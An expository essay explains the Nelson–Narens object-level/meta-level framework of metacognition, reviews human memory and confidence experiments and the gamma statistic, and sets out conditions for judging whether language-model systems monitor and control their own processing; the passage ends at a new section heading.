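# The Nelson–Narens framework of object level and meta level, applied to machines

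## The 1990 framework and what it requires

Metacognition is cognition about one's own cognition. Judging that one has not absorbed a chapter is metacognition, and so is deciding to reread it because of that judgment. The psychologist John Flavell coined the term in the 1970s, along with "metamemory" for metacognition about one's own memory. The experiments began slightly earlier. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, traces them to Josef Hart, who showed in 1965 that people can judge fairly reliably whether they know something they can't currently recall.

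The Nelson–Narens framework describes how metacognition is organised. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides mental processes into an object level, which does the task, such as recalling a word, and a meta level, which is directed at the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the opposite direction. The original framework has further requirements that later summaries often omit.

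Researchers in artificial intelligence have used the framework. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, rewrote it as an algorithm for language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. They offer the algorithm as a vocabulary and report no test of it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) draws on the framework to set a criterion for judging language-model agents, which pursue a task over many steps. Determining whether any such system has the structure that Nelson and Narens described requires a precise account of that structure.

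### The student and the examination

Nelson and Narens were writing for other experimental psychologists who studied memory. Around 1975 they became interested in two findings because the theories of the day could not explain them. People who fail to recall an answer can still say, with better than chance accuracy, whether they will recognise it later. People can also report that they do not know something faster than they could search their memory for it. Both findings are odd if recall is simply a search that succeeds or fails, because the person seems to have information about the contents of memory without having the contents.

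Nelson and Narens connected the parts of their framework through the example of a college student preparing for an examination. Before studying, the student decides how well the material must be learned and makes a plan. While studying, the student decides which method to use, how long to spend on each item and when to stop. During the examination, the student decides whether to search memory for an answer, how long to keep searching and whether to write down what comes to mind. Each decision requires some estimate of the state of the student's own memory. The framework is meant to explain where these estimates come from and how they are used.

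### Three principles

The first principle is that cognitive processes split into two or more interrelated levels. Nelson and Narens took the names "object level" and "meta level" from the mathematician David Hilbert, who had called the study of mathematical proofs "metamathematics", and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had called a language for describing another language a "metalanguage". Nelson and Narens needed only two levels, though they noted that one could add more.

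The second principle is that the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, meaning one that changes as the object level does. Nelson and Narens gave a mental simulation as an example. They relied on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby for the claim that a controller needs such a model. The student's model might be only a running sense of which words they have memorized and how quickly they are learning the rest.

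The third principle defines control and monitoring by the direction in which information flows. Nelson and Narens compared them to speaking into a telephone handset and listening to it. In control, information from the meta level changes the object-level process or its state, which causes the object level to start, continue or stop an action. Control alone gives the meta level no information about the object level, so the system also needs monitoring, in which information from the object level updates the meta level's model of the object level. "No change" counts as a possible update, since it matters to a student that ten more minutes have passed without progress.

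Nelson and Narens added that "the object-level has no model of the meta-level". The framework is asymmetric because only the meta-level models and controls the other level, although information moves in both directions. Oh and Gobet keep this asymmetry in their translation.

The framework does not require introspective reports to be accurate. Early psychologists treated these reports as descriptions of the mind, and introspection fell into disrepute because the descriptions were unreliable. Nelson and Narens proposed treating the reports as behaviour to be explained. They compared introspection to a telescope. An astronomer looks through it at the stars, while an optics researcher examines the telescope itself to learn what it shows correctly and what it distorts. A distorted report still matters if the system acts on it. For example, a student who wrongly believes she has memorized a word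 will stop studying it, and her belief explains why she stopped as well as a true one would.

### Three mechanisms that lack the structure

The figure that introduces the framework has a lower panel, which later summaries seldom mention. The panel shows three mechanisms for contrast, each lacking part of the structure.

In one case, the meta level sends commands to the object level but gets no feedback. A garden sprinkler on a timer works this way, so it waters the lawn even when it rains. A student who spends exactly two minutes on every word, whatever happens, is also studying without feedback.

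Another is "spylike", meaning that it has information about a system but no control over it. Nelson and Narens gave the example of a time traveller who can learn about the past but is not allowed to affect it.

The remaining mechanism is a symmetric pair, which Nelson and Narens illustrated with two department chairmen discussing their departments. The chairmen communicate a great deal, but each has the same relation to the other, so neither is the meta level.

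The spy matters most for what follows, because much research on machines looks only at monitoring. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, takes from the framework the idea that a system may monitor without controlling, control without monitoring, or do both in a coupled way. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* attributes a "monitoring-without-control case" to Nelson and Narens and applies the label to models that have signals about their own reliability but fail to act on them. Both readings have some basis in the text, since Nelson and Narens called the two components logically independent. But the 1990 chapter's example of monitoring without control is the spy, which it includes as a contrast. If a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy but its behaviour would be the same without that confidence, the model has only one of the two relations that the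 third principle names, and so does not meet the definition.

This reading is open to dispute, because the caption explicitly rules out the term "meta-level" only for the two chairmen, and excluding the other two mechanisms depends on the third principle. That principle seems clear enough, though, since it posits two relations and the upper panel shows both. A fairer objection is that much of Nelson and Narens's own work measured the accuracy of judgments without testing whether those judgments then changed anything. Such experiments leave open whether control occurred.

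### What the authors added in 1994

In their 1994 chapter *Why Investigate Metacognition?*, Nelson and Narens clarified several points in the first version of the framework.

Nelson and Narens made explicit that control can change a mechanism as well as its input. In a heating system, control includes both a thermostat switching the system on and off, which leaves the machinery unchanged, and a change to the fan belt, which alters the machinery. Similarly, a student can go over a word again using the same method or adopt a new one.

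Nelson and Narens's 1994 chapter also says that the two levels operate at the same time. An examiner who marks a finished essay receives information about the writing and can send it back to be redone, but does not meet this condition, because the examiner was not involved while the essay was being written. A teacher who reads over the writer's shoulder and interrupts comes closer. The 1990 text does not state the condition explicitly, though its description of a model that changes along with an ongoing process suggests it.

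"Meta" is a relative term in the 1994 account. A process can be the meta level for one process and the object level for another, much as a manager supervises staff and reports to a director. The boundary between levels can be fuzzy, but occasional unclear cases do not invalidate the distinction.

These points together show that the meta level does not need a location of its own. The levels are levels of processes, and a process is the meta level because of its relation to another process. Having separate offices and separate heads does not make either of the two chairmen a meta level, and two processes that share all their hardware could stand in the right relation. Nelson and Narens also held that a theorist can analyze any component of the framework in finer detail, and that nobody needs to fix the smallest components in advance. Someone who applies the framework to a neural network therefore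 needs to show that one process carries information about another and changes it, but does not need to find a region devoted to metacognition.

### Six conditions

Nelson and Narens numbered three principles. Some combine several conditions, and a system can meet one but not another, so it is more useful to list the conditions separately. The first five below come from the 1990 text and the last from 1994.

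1. Two levels. One process does the task and a different process takes that process as its object. A second process that works on the same task, or on the outside world, does not count.
2. Monitoring. Information flows from the object level to the meta level. Information about the question alone (that it is long, or about chemistry) is not information about the process that answers it.
3. Control. Information flows from the meta level to the object level and changes its state or the way it works. A report that changes nothing leaves this condition unmet.
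4. Asymmetry. The meta level models and controls the object level, and the object level does not model or control the meta level.
5. A self-model that monitoring updates. The meta level holds some representation of the object level, and that representation changes as information comes in. It may be wrong. A fixed estimate, however accurate, fails.
6. Both levels working at the same time. The meta level is active while the object level is still at work on the task.

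The list of conditions includes neither consciousness nor language. Proust describes a dispute in philosophy and psychology between "monists", for whom uncertainty is metacognitive only if the thinker explicitly represents it in a judgment about their own mind, and "dualists", who hold that a feeling can carry the uncertainty without any such judgment. The dualists point to infants and monkeys, which decline difficult trials or look for help although they show no sign of reasoning about minds. The monists suspect that simple learning from rewards explains these results, and ask why keeping one's balance should not then count as metacognition too. Proust places the three principles in a tradition of feedback loops, in which a system compares its present state with a desired one, acts, and compares again. On that reading, the fifth condition requires a model but not a belief that the system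 could put into words. Nelson and Narens would presumably answer the objection about balance by saying that the first principle is about cognitive processes, and that staying upright is not one.

### The judgments people make

Nobody can observe monitoring directly, so Nelson and Narens relied on what people report and sorted the reports by when they occur and what they are about.

| Judgment | When it occurs | What it is about | What it is checked against |
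|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Before study | Items not yet learned: how hard each will be | How quickly the person learns them |
| Judgment of learning | During or after study | Items the person can recall now: future test performance | The later test |
| Feeling of knowing | During or after study, including during a test | Items the person cannot recall now: whether the answer is nevertheless known or will be remembered later | Usually a later recognition test |
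| Retrospective confidence | After an answer | The answer just given: whether it is correct | The correctness of that answer |

All of these judgments except retrospective confidence are predictions. People might casually call all four "confidence", but they need not draw on the same information. Nelson and Narens noted that the three predictive judgments correlate only weakly with one another, and concluded that they probably reflect somewhat different aspects of memory.

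They also warned against treating reported confidence as a direct measure of the internal signal. Suppose a student has thought of two plausible answers and feels strongly about each, but can write down only one. Her reported confidence in the written answer may be low, because the other could be right. Once she learns that the written answer was wrong, she may report a strong feeling of knowing, since the remaining answer must be correct. Her memory has barely changed. The rating a person gives depends on the question and the alternatives as well as on the internal signal.

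### One word, step by step

The following numbers are invented. A student has a French test in a week, and one of the words is *hirondelle*, a swallow.

She begins by setting what Nelson and Narens call the norm of study, the degree of mastery she believes she must reach now. It combines how easily she wants to recall the word on the test with the extra learning she thinks necessary to survive the delay. They gave no equation. Oh and Gobet write it as a target multiplied by one plus an allowance for forgetting. If she wants 75 on a scale of her own and allows a fifth for a week's forgetting, the norm is 75 × (1 + 0.2) = 90. (The scale cannot be a plain probability of recall, because a target of 90 would then give an impossible 108 per cent.)

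She repeats the word to herself, covers the page, tries to recall it and judges her mastery at 40. That is below 90, so she goes on. After another round of repetition she judges it at 50. She can now estimate both how well she knows the word and how fast she is learning it. At ten points a round, she would need four more rounds. Nelson and Narens supposed that people have a "metacognitive library" of strategies, with an estimate of how fast each one works for each kind of item. By the estimate in hers, picturing the thing gains about twenty points a round for concrete nouns. She switches to that strategy, imagines a swallow under the eaves, and reaches 70 and then 90. She has met the norm, so she turns to the next word.

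The object level here is the process that puts the word into memory. Her judgments are monitoring, and her running estimate of level and rate is the self-model. Another round of repetition changes the state of the object level, switching to imagery changes how it works, and moving to the next word ends it. If she had rated the word carefully after each round but still given it the four rounds of repetition she had planned for every word, she would have been monitoring her learning without using the results to control it.

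The 90 may be wrong. She makes the judgment while the word is fresh in her mind, and Nelson and Narens point out that people may then be relying on short-term memory, which will not help them in a week.

The same structure governs retrieval in the examination. Before the student properly searches her memory, she has a quick feeling of knowing. Say that she searches whenever this feeling exceeds 50, and that for *hirondelle* it is 70. No answer comes. The feeling falls to 60 and she keeps trying, but when it reaches 45 she leaves a blank. For another word she does find an answer, with a confidence of 55. Because wrong answers lose marks, she has set a threshold of 60, so she looks for a better one. When she finds none, she lowers the threshold to 50 and writes down the answer she has. Nelson and Narens allowed for thresholds that move in this way, and for the effect of rewards and penalties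 on them. They took the search itself to be automatic once it has begun; the student chooses the cues and decides whether to carry on or stop.

Psychologists have objected to the study loop as an account of what learners do. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) class it as a "discrepancy reduction" model, in which people work to close the gap between present and desired mastery. They argue that such models appear unable to explain newer data, and propose instead that learners favour material just beyond their present grasp, the "region of proximal learning".

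A deeper objection is that the loop has judgment determining study time, when the influence may also run the other way. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, compare this with the old question of whether we run because we are afraid or are afraid because we run. A learner may work on a word until they have learned it, then judge it poorly learned because it took so much work. The paper presents evidence for both directions, sometimes within one situation. When the learner chooses to invest more effort, the effort should raise the feeling of having learned; when the item requires more effort, the effort should lower that feeling.

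Both objections leave the two levels and the two flows of information intact. The objection from Koriat and colleagues does raise the standard of proof for the third condition, because a correlation between a system's self-reports and its next actions is compatible with either causal direction. To establish control, someone has to change the judgment and see whether the behaviour changes with it, or find an equally good way to tell the directions apart.

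### Measuring whether the judgments are any good

Judgments can be good in two separate respects. Discrimination, which psychologists also call resolution or relative accuracy, is how well judgments separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration, which they also call absolute accuracy, is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right.

For discrimination Nelson and Narens used a statistic called gamma, which the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal had devised. One takes every pair consisting of a right answer and a wrong answer. The pair is concordant if the right answer received the higher judgment and discordant if the wrong answer did. Ties drop out. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

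G = (C − D) / (C + D).

The result runs from +1, where every right answer outranks every wrong one, through 0 to −1, where the order is exactly backwards.

Suppose that the student, again with invented numbers, finishes studying five words and predicts her chance of recalling each on the test.

| Word | Predicted chance of recall | Test, case A | Test, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | right | right |
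| 2 | 84% | right | wrong |
| 3 | 81% | wrong | right |
| 4 | 78% | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | 75% | wrong | wrong |

In case A, two answers are right and three are wrong, which makes six right–wrong pairs. Both right answers rank above all three wrong ones, so C = 6, D = 0 and G = +1, which means her discrimination is perfect. But her predictions average 81 per cent and she got 40 per cent right, so she was overconfident by 41 points. Nelson and Narens mention that one of their own experiments produced this combination.

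In case B, word 1 still ranks above all three wrong answers. Word 3 ranks above words 4 and 5 but below word 2. That gives C = 5, D = 1 and G = 4/6, or about 0.67. Her discrimination has dropped, but her overconfidence is unchanged because her average prediction and her score are the same as before.

The opposite combination is also possible. If she had predicted 40 per cent for every word, her average would have matched her score, but her predictions would not have distinguished the words she knew from the ones she didn't. Every pair would have been a tie, and gamma would have been undefined because C + D would have been zero.

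Both properties affect control. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) describes a test that penalises wrong answers and lets students leave blanks. A student with perfect discrimination can hand in all her right answers and withhold all the wrong ones, while an equally knowledgeable student who discriminates poorly loses marks by handing in wrong answers and withholding right ones. But perfect discrimination helps only if the threshold is in the right place. In case A the student ranked the words perfectly, and a threshold between 81 and 84 would have separated the learned words from the unlearned ones. She had aimed for 75, however, and every word met that mark, so she stopped studying three words that she went on to get wrong.

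If there are no ties, gamma (G) can be converted to a probability. (G + 1)/2 is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher judgment than a randomly chosen wrong one. In case B, it is 5/6. This probability equals the area under the ROC curve from signal detection theory, which plots the share of right answers a person accepts against the share of wrong answers they accept, at every possible threshold.

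Researchers have long disputed how far to trust gamma. Nelson recommended it in 1984, partly because, as Vuorre and Metcalfe recall, he claimed that it was independent of how well people did on the task. Nelson and Narens added that it requires no assumption about the shape of the underlying distributions and that ties do not affect it. Higham and Higham dispute the point about ties. They sort one invented set of 50 judgments into ten levels of confidence, then five, then two. Fewer levels produce more ties, and gamma rises from 0.904 to 0.915 to 0.932, although the person and the answers stay the same. They also accept earlier demonstrations that gamma changes with a person's general readiness to be confident, which a pure measure of discrimination should not do.

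A low gamma can also mislead. Nelson and Narens compared people to a pan balance, which fails to distinguish two nearly equal weights. If all the questions are about equally hard, even a person who monitors well will score poorly. Gammas from different sets of questions or different confidence scales are therefore not directly comparable.

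## The framework tested on people

The first experiment that Nelson and Narens ran on metamemory, in 1976, suggested that people cannot monitor their memories at all. Volunteers saw number-word pairs once each, then compared the items two at a time and said which they felt surer of knowing. Their judgments were consistent, in that anyone who put A above B and B above C would very probably put A above C. But the judgments were almost useless for predicting which items the same people would recognise later, so Nelson and Narens compared them to the image in a fun-house mirror, which is wrong in the same way every time.

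Further experiments up to 1979 gave the same result, and for a while the two psychologists considered whether people might be poor at monitoring. They dropped that idea after looking at how well their volunteers had learned the material.

### Monitoring depends on learning

In the later experiments, after the learning phase, people tried to recall every item, judged the ones they had missed, and then took a multiple-choice recognition test on those. The test showed how accurate the judgments were. In 1980 Nelson and Narens varied the amount of learning and the delay before the test.

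| Correct recalls of each item while learning | Delay before the test | Items recalled | Mean gamma for the missed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 week | 29% | 0.15 |
| One | 4 weeks | 15% | 0.14 |
| Four | 4 weeks | 38% | 0.36 |

Waiting three extra weeks made no difference to gamma, but extra learning did. An experiment published in 1982 showed a sharper contrast. Four weeks after learning, the median gamma was 0.00 for items people had learned to one correct recall and 0.41 for items they had learned to four.

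Nelson and Narens explained this by the differences between items. Overlearning seems to spread items apart in memory, which gives people larger differences to detect when they make a judgment. Two results from their laboratory fit this explanation. When people ranked general-knowledge questions by feeling of knowing, gamma was 0.00 for questions next to each other in the ranking and 0.77 for the top against the bottom. In a 1985 study by Leonesio, a statistical correction for item difficulty reduced gamma for overlearned items from 0.28 to 0.01. The second result suggests that people may know little about their memory of an item beyond how hard the item is, which makes it harder to call these judgments monitoring.

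In another experiment, people's judgments did not reflect some of the information in their memory. People who had failed a general-knowledge question saw it again while either the right answer or a piece of nonsense flashed up very briefly. They then recalled the answer with a probability of 0.28 after seeing the answer and 0.10 after seeing the nonsense. Their average feeling-of-knowing ratings were 5.4 and 5.2 respectively, which is not a significant difference. The effect of the flash might have worn off while people tried to recall the answer, so in a second experiment they gave the rating at once, and it came to 6.1 in both cases. Nelson and Narens concluded that the feeling of knowing draws on what is well established in long-term memory and does not detect what has only just arrived. Monitoring in people is therefore selective, because something can change a person's answer without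 changing their estimate of whether they know it.

### The Target, the Observer and the Judge

Nelson and Narens next asked whether people have privileged access to their own memories, meaning that they can use information that an outside observer of their behaviour cannot. With Jameson and Leonesio, they designed an experiment that had three roles.

The Target answered general-knowledge questions until he or she had missed fifteen, then ranked those fifteen by how likely he or she was to recognise the answer. The Observer sat in the room and could see the Target's face, how long the Target paused, what the Target typed, and how the Target did on related questions. The Judge saw neither the Target nor the Target's answers. Both the Observer and the Judge ranked the same fifteen questions by how likely *the Target* was to recognise the answer. Finally, the Target took a recognition test with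 four alternatives per question.

The design works by subtraction, comparing three roles that have progressively more information. The Judge knows only how hard the questions are. The Observer knows this and has also seen the Target's behaviour. The Target has all of this information and perhaps something more, such as a memory of having learned the answer at school.

All three predicted the Target's results better than chance. The Target did significantly better than the Judge. The Observer scored between them and did not differ significantly from either. Overall accuracy was rather low, so the group ran the experiment again with a wider range of questions, eight alternatives instead of four, and the Observer behind a one-way mirror. Accuracy rose, but the order of the three and the pattern of significant differences stayed the same.

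Nelson and Narens inferred that people have idiosyncratic information about their memories and that it improves their predictions. The difference between Target and Judge supports this. To show that the information is also private, the Target would have to predict more accurately than the Observer. Neither experiment established that the Target did, that the two were equal, or that watching helped the Observer at all. The result is therefore inconclusive about privileged access in the strict sense.

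Comparisons with averages are harder on the individual. In a 1986 study, people's own feelings of knowing predicted their later performance on missed items with a mean gamma of 0.28. Predictions built from the average of their peers' feelings of knowing managed only 0.12, so it did matter whose memory the judgment was about. But predictions built from normative difficulty, the share of people in general who can recall each answer, reached 0.38. A table of norms knew more about what these people would recognise than they did. (Trying to guess the norms did not help them, perhaps because people guess badly how many others know something that they themselves can't recall.)

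Calogero, in the same laboratory, then gave people the norms while they made their judgments. Their gamma was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for people without the norms and 0.55 for the norms alone. Whatever people added from their own memories raised gamma by about 0.03, and Nelson and Narens report no test of whether that is more than noise.

### Studying until sure

In an experiment that Nelson and Leonesio published in 1988, college students studied a list at their own pace, with instructions to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test. They recalled 49 per cent of the items.

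Critics such as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had stressed how distorted people's reports about their own minds can be. Nelson and Narens replied that even a distorted report matters if the person acts on it. When the students felt sure, they were wrong about half the time, but on this view their confidence still determined when they stopped.

That reply is fair, but it depends entirely on control, where the 1990 evidence is weakest. The students spent longer on items they had judged harder beforehand, though the correlation was far from perfect. In other experiments, people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched longer before giving up on a question. Both results link a judgment to a later action, but no one changed the judgment to see whether the action would change too.

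Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, propose a rival account of why the students stopped, in which people attend to how fast they are learning and stop when the rate seems close to zero. After someone has studied one word for long enough, further study adds nothing, even though a test a week later would show that they had not retained it. Stopping at that point is sensible, and it produces scores like 49 per cent without anyone misjudging how well they know the words. This account also avoids a problem with the older one, which implies that someone faced with an unlearnable item should study it forever. Nelson and Narens themselves noted that their students had a single session with each item, whereas people routinely master things over several.

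People's choices about what to study look reasonable. Metcalfe and Kornell asked 24 Columbia University students to choose half of a set of general-knowledge questions to study, and 22 of the students chose the harder ones, according to published norms. They also cite a 1972 experiment by Atkinson in which students who chose which vocabulary to study learned about as much as students whose vocabulary was chosen by a computer based on their past performance.

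In *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (2025), people's predictions about their own performance were more efficient when expressed through bets than when stated outright. Studies that collect only stated confidence may therefore underestimate how well people can monitor their own performance.

### Whether confidence needs a second level

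The framework's first condition is two levels, and a long tradition of research on confidence does without the second one. Signal detection theory treats a decision as a comparison between a noisy internal reading and a cut-off. Suppose that a cloud of dots moves either left (*d* = −1) or right (*d* = +1). The viewer gets a reading X, which is *d* plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and answers "right" if X is above zero. On a first-order account confidence comes from the same reading. If both directions are equally common, the probability that the dots are moving right is

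P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²)).

With σ = 1, readings of 0.5 and 0.05 both produce the answer "right", with confidences of 0.73 and 0.52 respectively. Confidence can't go below 0.5, because any reading that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left".

People do go below 0.5, though. They press the wrong key in a simple task and know at once that it was wrong. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, take this as a reason to consider a second-order account, in which the decision rests on one reading, X_act, and confidence on another, X_conf. The two readings are correlated but not identical. Confidence then works like a judgment of somebody else's answer: the person considers their own evidence and the answer given, and infers how likely the one who answered was to be right. Formally,

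P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d),

where *a* is the answer. The first factor is what the second reading indicates about the dots. The second factor is how likely the decision process was to give that answer in each case.

In one trial with invented numbers, both readings have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The person answers "right", but X_conf is −1.5, which favours left. On that reading alone, the probability of right is 0.047 and of left 0.953. The decision process would answer "right" with probability 0.386 if the dots were moving right, and 0.074 if they were moving left. Multiplied by the probabilities of right and left, these give 0.018 and 0.071. The confidence in the answer is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.071), or about 0.2, which means the person has detected an error.

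When X_conf is zero, it favours neither side, so a first-order observer's confidence would be 0.5. On the second-order account, confidence is about 0.72, because the answer is itself evidence when the decision process is usually right.

A postdecisional account falls between the two. On this account, confidence uses the original reading plus whatever evidence arrives after the answer, and it can also fall below 0.5. Brain recordings in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* support the account for judgments that people make after a delay, since evidence kept accumulating after people had committed to an answer, even with nothing more to look at. Fleming and Daw compared the three accounts on three kinds of behaviour.

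| Behaviour | First-order | Postdecisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a clearer stimulus, confidence rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People detect their own errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Giving an answer changes confidence | No | No | Yes |

Error detection counts against the simplest first-order account but does not establish the second-order one. The last row is needed for that. Fleming and Daw's model implies that people who rate their confidence after answering should separate right from wrong answers better than people who rate it before, and should be less confident overall. Fleming and Daw found a published test by Siedlecka and colleagues, who had asked people whether a word solved an anagram and had them rate their confidence either before or after deciding. Ratings made after the decision separated right from wrong answers better.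 They were also lower, but not significantly.

In another experiment that Fleming and Daw cite, researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that prepares movements. The pulse lowered people's confidence in correct answers when it clashed with their response and raised that confidence when it matched, but it did not change their accuracy. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* belongs to the same line of work and reports the finding stated in its title.

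This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, partly because answering takes time, which allows further processing. Another group also found that choosing made later confidence more accurate, but explained it as interference with a second stage of evidence-gathering. Fleming and Daw also show that a person who accumulates evidence but forgets some of it should rely on their own answer in much the same way. They do not claim that confidence is always second-order. Their equations reduce to the first-order account when the two readings have equal noise and a correlation of 1, so people might be close to first-order in one task and far from it in another. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* compared first-order and second-order models of people's ratings of agency, the sense that one caused something, and favored the first-order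 model.

This bears on Nelson and Narens's framework less than the shared vocabulary suggests. The postdecisional account does not supply a meta level, because it only adds more evidence about the dots. The second-order account does, because it has a process that infers the state of the decision process. But a defender of the framework can also fit first-order confidence into it. If one process reads how far X lies from zero and makes the viewer look again when the distance is small, it is informed by the decision process and changes it, even though it has no evidence of its own. Fleming and Daw's "second-order" is therefore a stricter requirement than Nelson and Narens's "meta level".

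The boundary between cognitive and metacognitive processes also shifts with the person and the task. Koriat and Helstrup, in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, warn that it is not sharp, since the same type of process can be either. Csíkos (2022), in *Metacognitive and Non-Metacognitive Processes in Arithmetic Performance*, gives the example of 5 + 2. A small child follows a strategy, counting on from five with fingers. An adult, who is better at the sum, just retrieves 7, has no strategy to report, and may be doing nothing metacognitive.

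### Judgments that follow from effort

The framework's arrows suggest that the meta level first assesses the object level and then acts on it. Koriat and colleagues call this Story 1 and contrast it with Story 2, in which people act first and judge by how the action went. For example, someone trying to remember a name starts searching, and a first letter or a number of syllables comes to mind. The feeling of knowing comes from these partial results, rather than being the basis for deciding to search. Story 2 also explains why the judgments are fairly accurate, since they reflect an actual attempt.

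A social psychology experiment cited by Koriat and colleagues shows how this can mislead. People who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. Recalling twelve was hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence that they were not very assertive.

Koriat and colleagues separate the two accounts by whether judgments rise or fall with effort. If fear makes a person run, the faster they run, the less afraid they should be afterwards; if running makes them afraid, more running should mean more fear. Koriat and colleagues therefore predict that judgments will rise with effort the learner chooses and fall with effort the item demands. Six of their experiments concern judgments of learning and a seventh extends the pattern to confidence, and they report support for both accounts. In *Knowing by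 Doing*, Koriat (2015) adds that the judgments rest on felt effort, and that study time is only a good indicator of it.

Story 2 is consistent with the asymmetry condition, under which the object level neither models nor controls the meta level, even though something that the framework classes as control now shapes the monitoring. When a learner notices how much effort a word took to learn, information about the object-level process reaches the meta level, which is what Nelson and Narens meant by monitoring. Nothing in Story 2 gives the process that memorises words a model of the process that judges it. Story 2 departs only from the usual causal order, and a loop has no fixed starting point. Koriat and colleagues allow that a feeling that arises from one action can guide the next.

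Story 2 is a bigger problem for the control condition. If hard words take longer to study, the extra time comes from the object level rather than from a decision at the meta level, and the judgment of learning only records it. A researcher who treats long study times alongside low judgments of learning as evidence of control may therefore be counting monitoring twice.

### A self-model made of cues

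Koriat has also argued that people infer how strong a memory is from cues, without inspecting the memory itself. These cues are how easily they learned the item, how quickly it comes to mind, how often they have studied it, and what they believe about memory in general. On the direct-access theory, by contrast, learners detect the strength of the memory trace directly. Koriat (2000) holds that feelings of knowing come from rules of thumb that work implicitly and unintentionally.

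The best evidence comes from cases where the cues are misleading. Koriat and Helstrup describe an experiment in which people answered questions and then predicted whether they would later be able to recall their answers unprompted. The faster an answer came, the more confident they were of recalling it, but the less likely they were to recall it. In another experiment, people studied word pairs for a test immediately afterward, a day later or a week later. Actual recall fell steeply with the delay, but the predictions were the same for all three. A separate group, asked how many words learners in general would recall after each delay, got the forgetting curve about right. People know that memories fade, but they did not use that knowledge when they made predictions while studying.

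Nelson and Gilispie found something similar for the feeling of knowing. Students studied a list until they had correctly recalled half of the items once and the other half five times. Weeks later, for each item they had forgotten, they said which half it came from and how strongly they felt they knew it. The feeling depended both on how often they had recalled the item and on how often they believed they had, but belief had the larger effect. An item they had recalled once but believed they had recalled five times felt better known than one they had recalled five times but believed they had recalled once.

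Research on reasoning gives the same impression. *Metareasoning* (Ball and Richardson, 2025) reviews experiments by Mata on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People were more confident when they were right, so they had some insight into their accuracy. But they said they were about as confident in their wrong answers to the puzzles as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions.

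People seem to have a self-model that monitoring updates for some judgments but not for others, because they use two kinds of cue. Ease of processing is information about the process, even if it is not the strength of the trace. A model assembled from such cues can be wrong and still count, since the framework allows for error. A belief such as "I am bad at names" is a weaker candidate, because it can stay the same whatever happens on a particular occasion.

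A different objection is that a feeling doesn't represent anything, and so cannot be a model. This objection underlies the dispute between monists, who think that metacognition requires a judgment about one's own mind, and dualists, who do not. Proust takes the dualist side in an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, relying heavily on studies of children who could not have said much about their own minds. In one experiment, three-year-olds could decline memory questions. When they were later tested on all the questions, they did better on the ones they had accepted. Other three-year-olds accepted and skipped questions sensibly even though they failed the standard test of understanding that someone can hold a false belief. Twenty-month-olds turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was.

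The monists' rival explanation, that the animals learned from rewards, fit the early experiments, which rewarded every trial. Computer simulations reproduced the animals' responses with simple association. Later experiments separated the task from the response that regulates it, and brain recordings showed activity that tracked confidence and did not depend on recent rewards. Proust reports a growing consensus that animals have a procedural kind of metacognition, which relies on past outcomes and not on beliefs about the mind. Monists such as Peter Carruthers still prefer the simpler explanation for both animals and infants.

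Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, offer the dualists an account of what a feeling could model. They propose that the brain uses changes in the body as cues to predict how quickly its errors in a mental task will shrink, and that the pleasant or unpleasant quality of the feeling is that prediction. A feeling of being stuck would then carry an estimate about the process without requiring a sentence about one's own mind. The proposal is theoretical and its details may be wrong, but it shows that the fifth condition does not depend on philosophers settling what a belief is.

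### What a fair comparison with machines may demand

The framework does not require monitoring to be highly accurate. People scored a median gamma of 0.00 on items they had learned once, predicted less accurately than a table of norms, and misjudged their own studying by half. A machine might likewise score low because it has learned the material thinly or because the questions are too alike. A high score doesn't prove that a machine monitors itself either, because judging the difficulty of the questions can produce one.

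*Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* describes three routes by which a confidence judgment can come to match accuracy: from the stimulus, from the processing that leads to the response, and from the response itself. The three-role experiment separates these fairly well. A Judge sees only the stimulus, while an Observer also sees the response and some outward signs of the processing. A machine that cannot predict its own successes better than a Judge can falls short of what people achieved. It would be unfair to also fail the machine for not beating an Observer, since the human Targets did not significantly beat theirs. Privileged access is interesting to test, but it isn't one of the six conditions.

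A machine also should not have to show second-order confidence in Fleming and Daw's sense, because it is still an open question how often people have it. Nor should it have to make statements about its own mind, since infants don't, or read its own memory directly, since on Koriat's account nobody can.

Control is harder to prove, because the human evidence for it is mostly correlational. The condition should be the same for people and machines, but the proof can be better for machines. An experimenter can often change the quantity that serves as a program's confidence and watch what the program does next, which is very hard to do with a student. If nobody has done this, the machine's control is unproven, like much of the students' control.

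The self-model should change when the machine's own processing changes and the question stays the same, but it need not register every change. People miss some changes too. Those who saw a flashed answer did not register the change in their own processing, and students with a test in a week expected to remember as much as those tested immediately.

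## The theorem behind the claim that a controller needs a model

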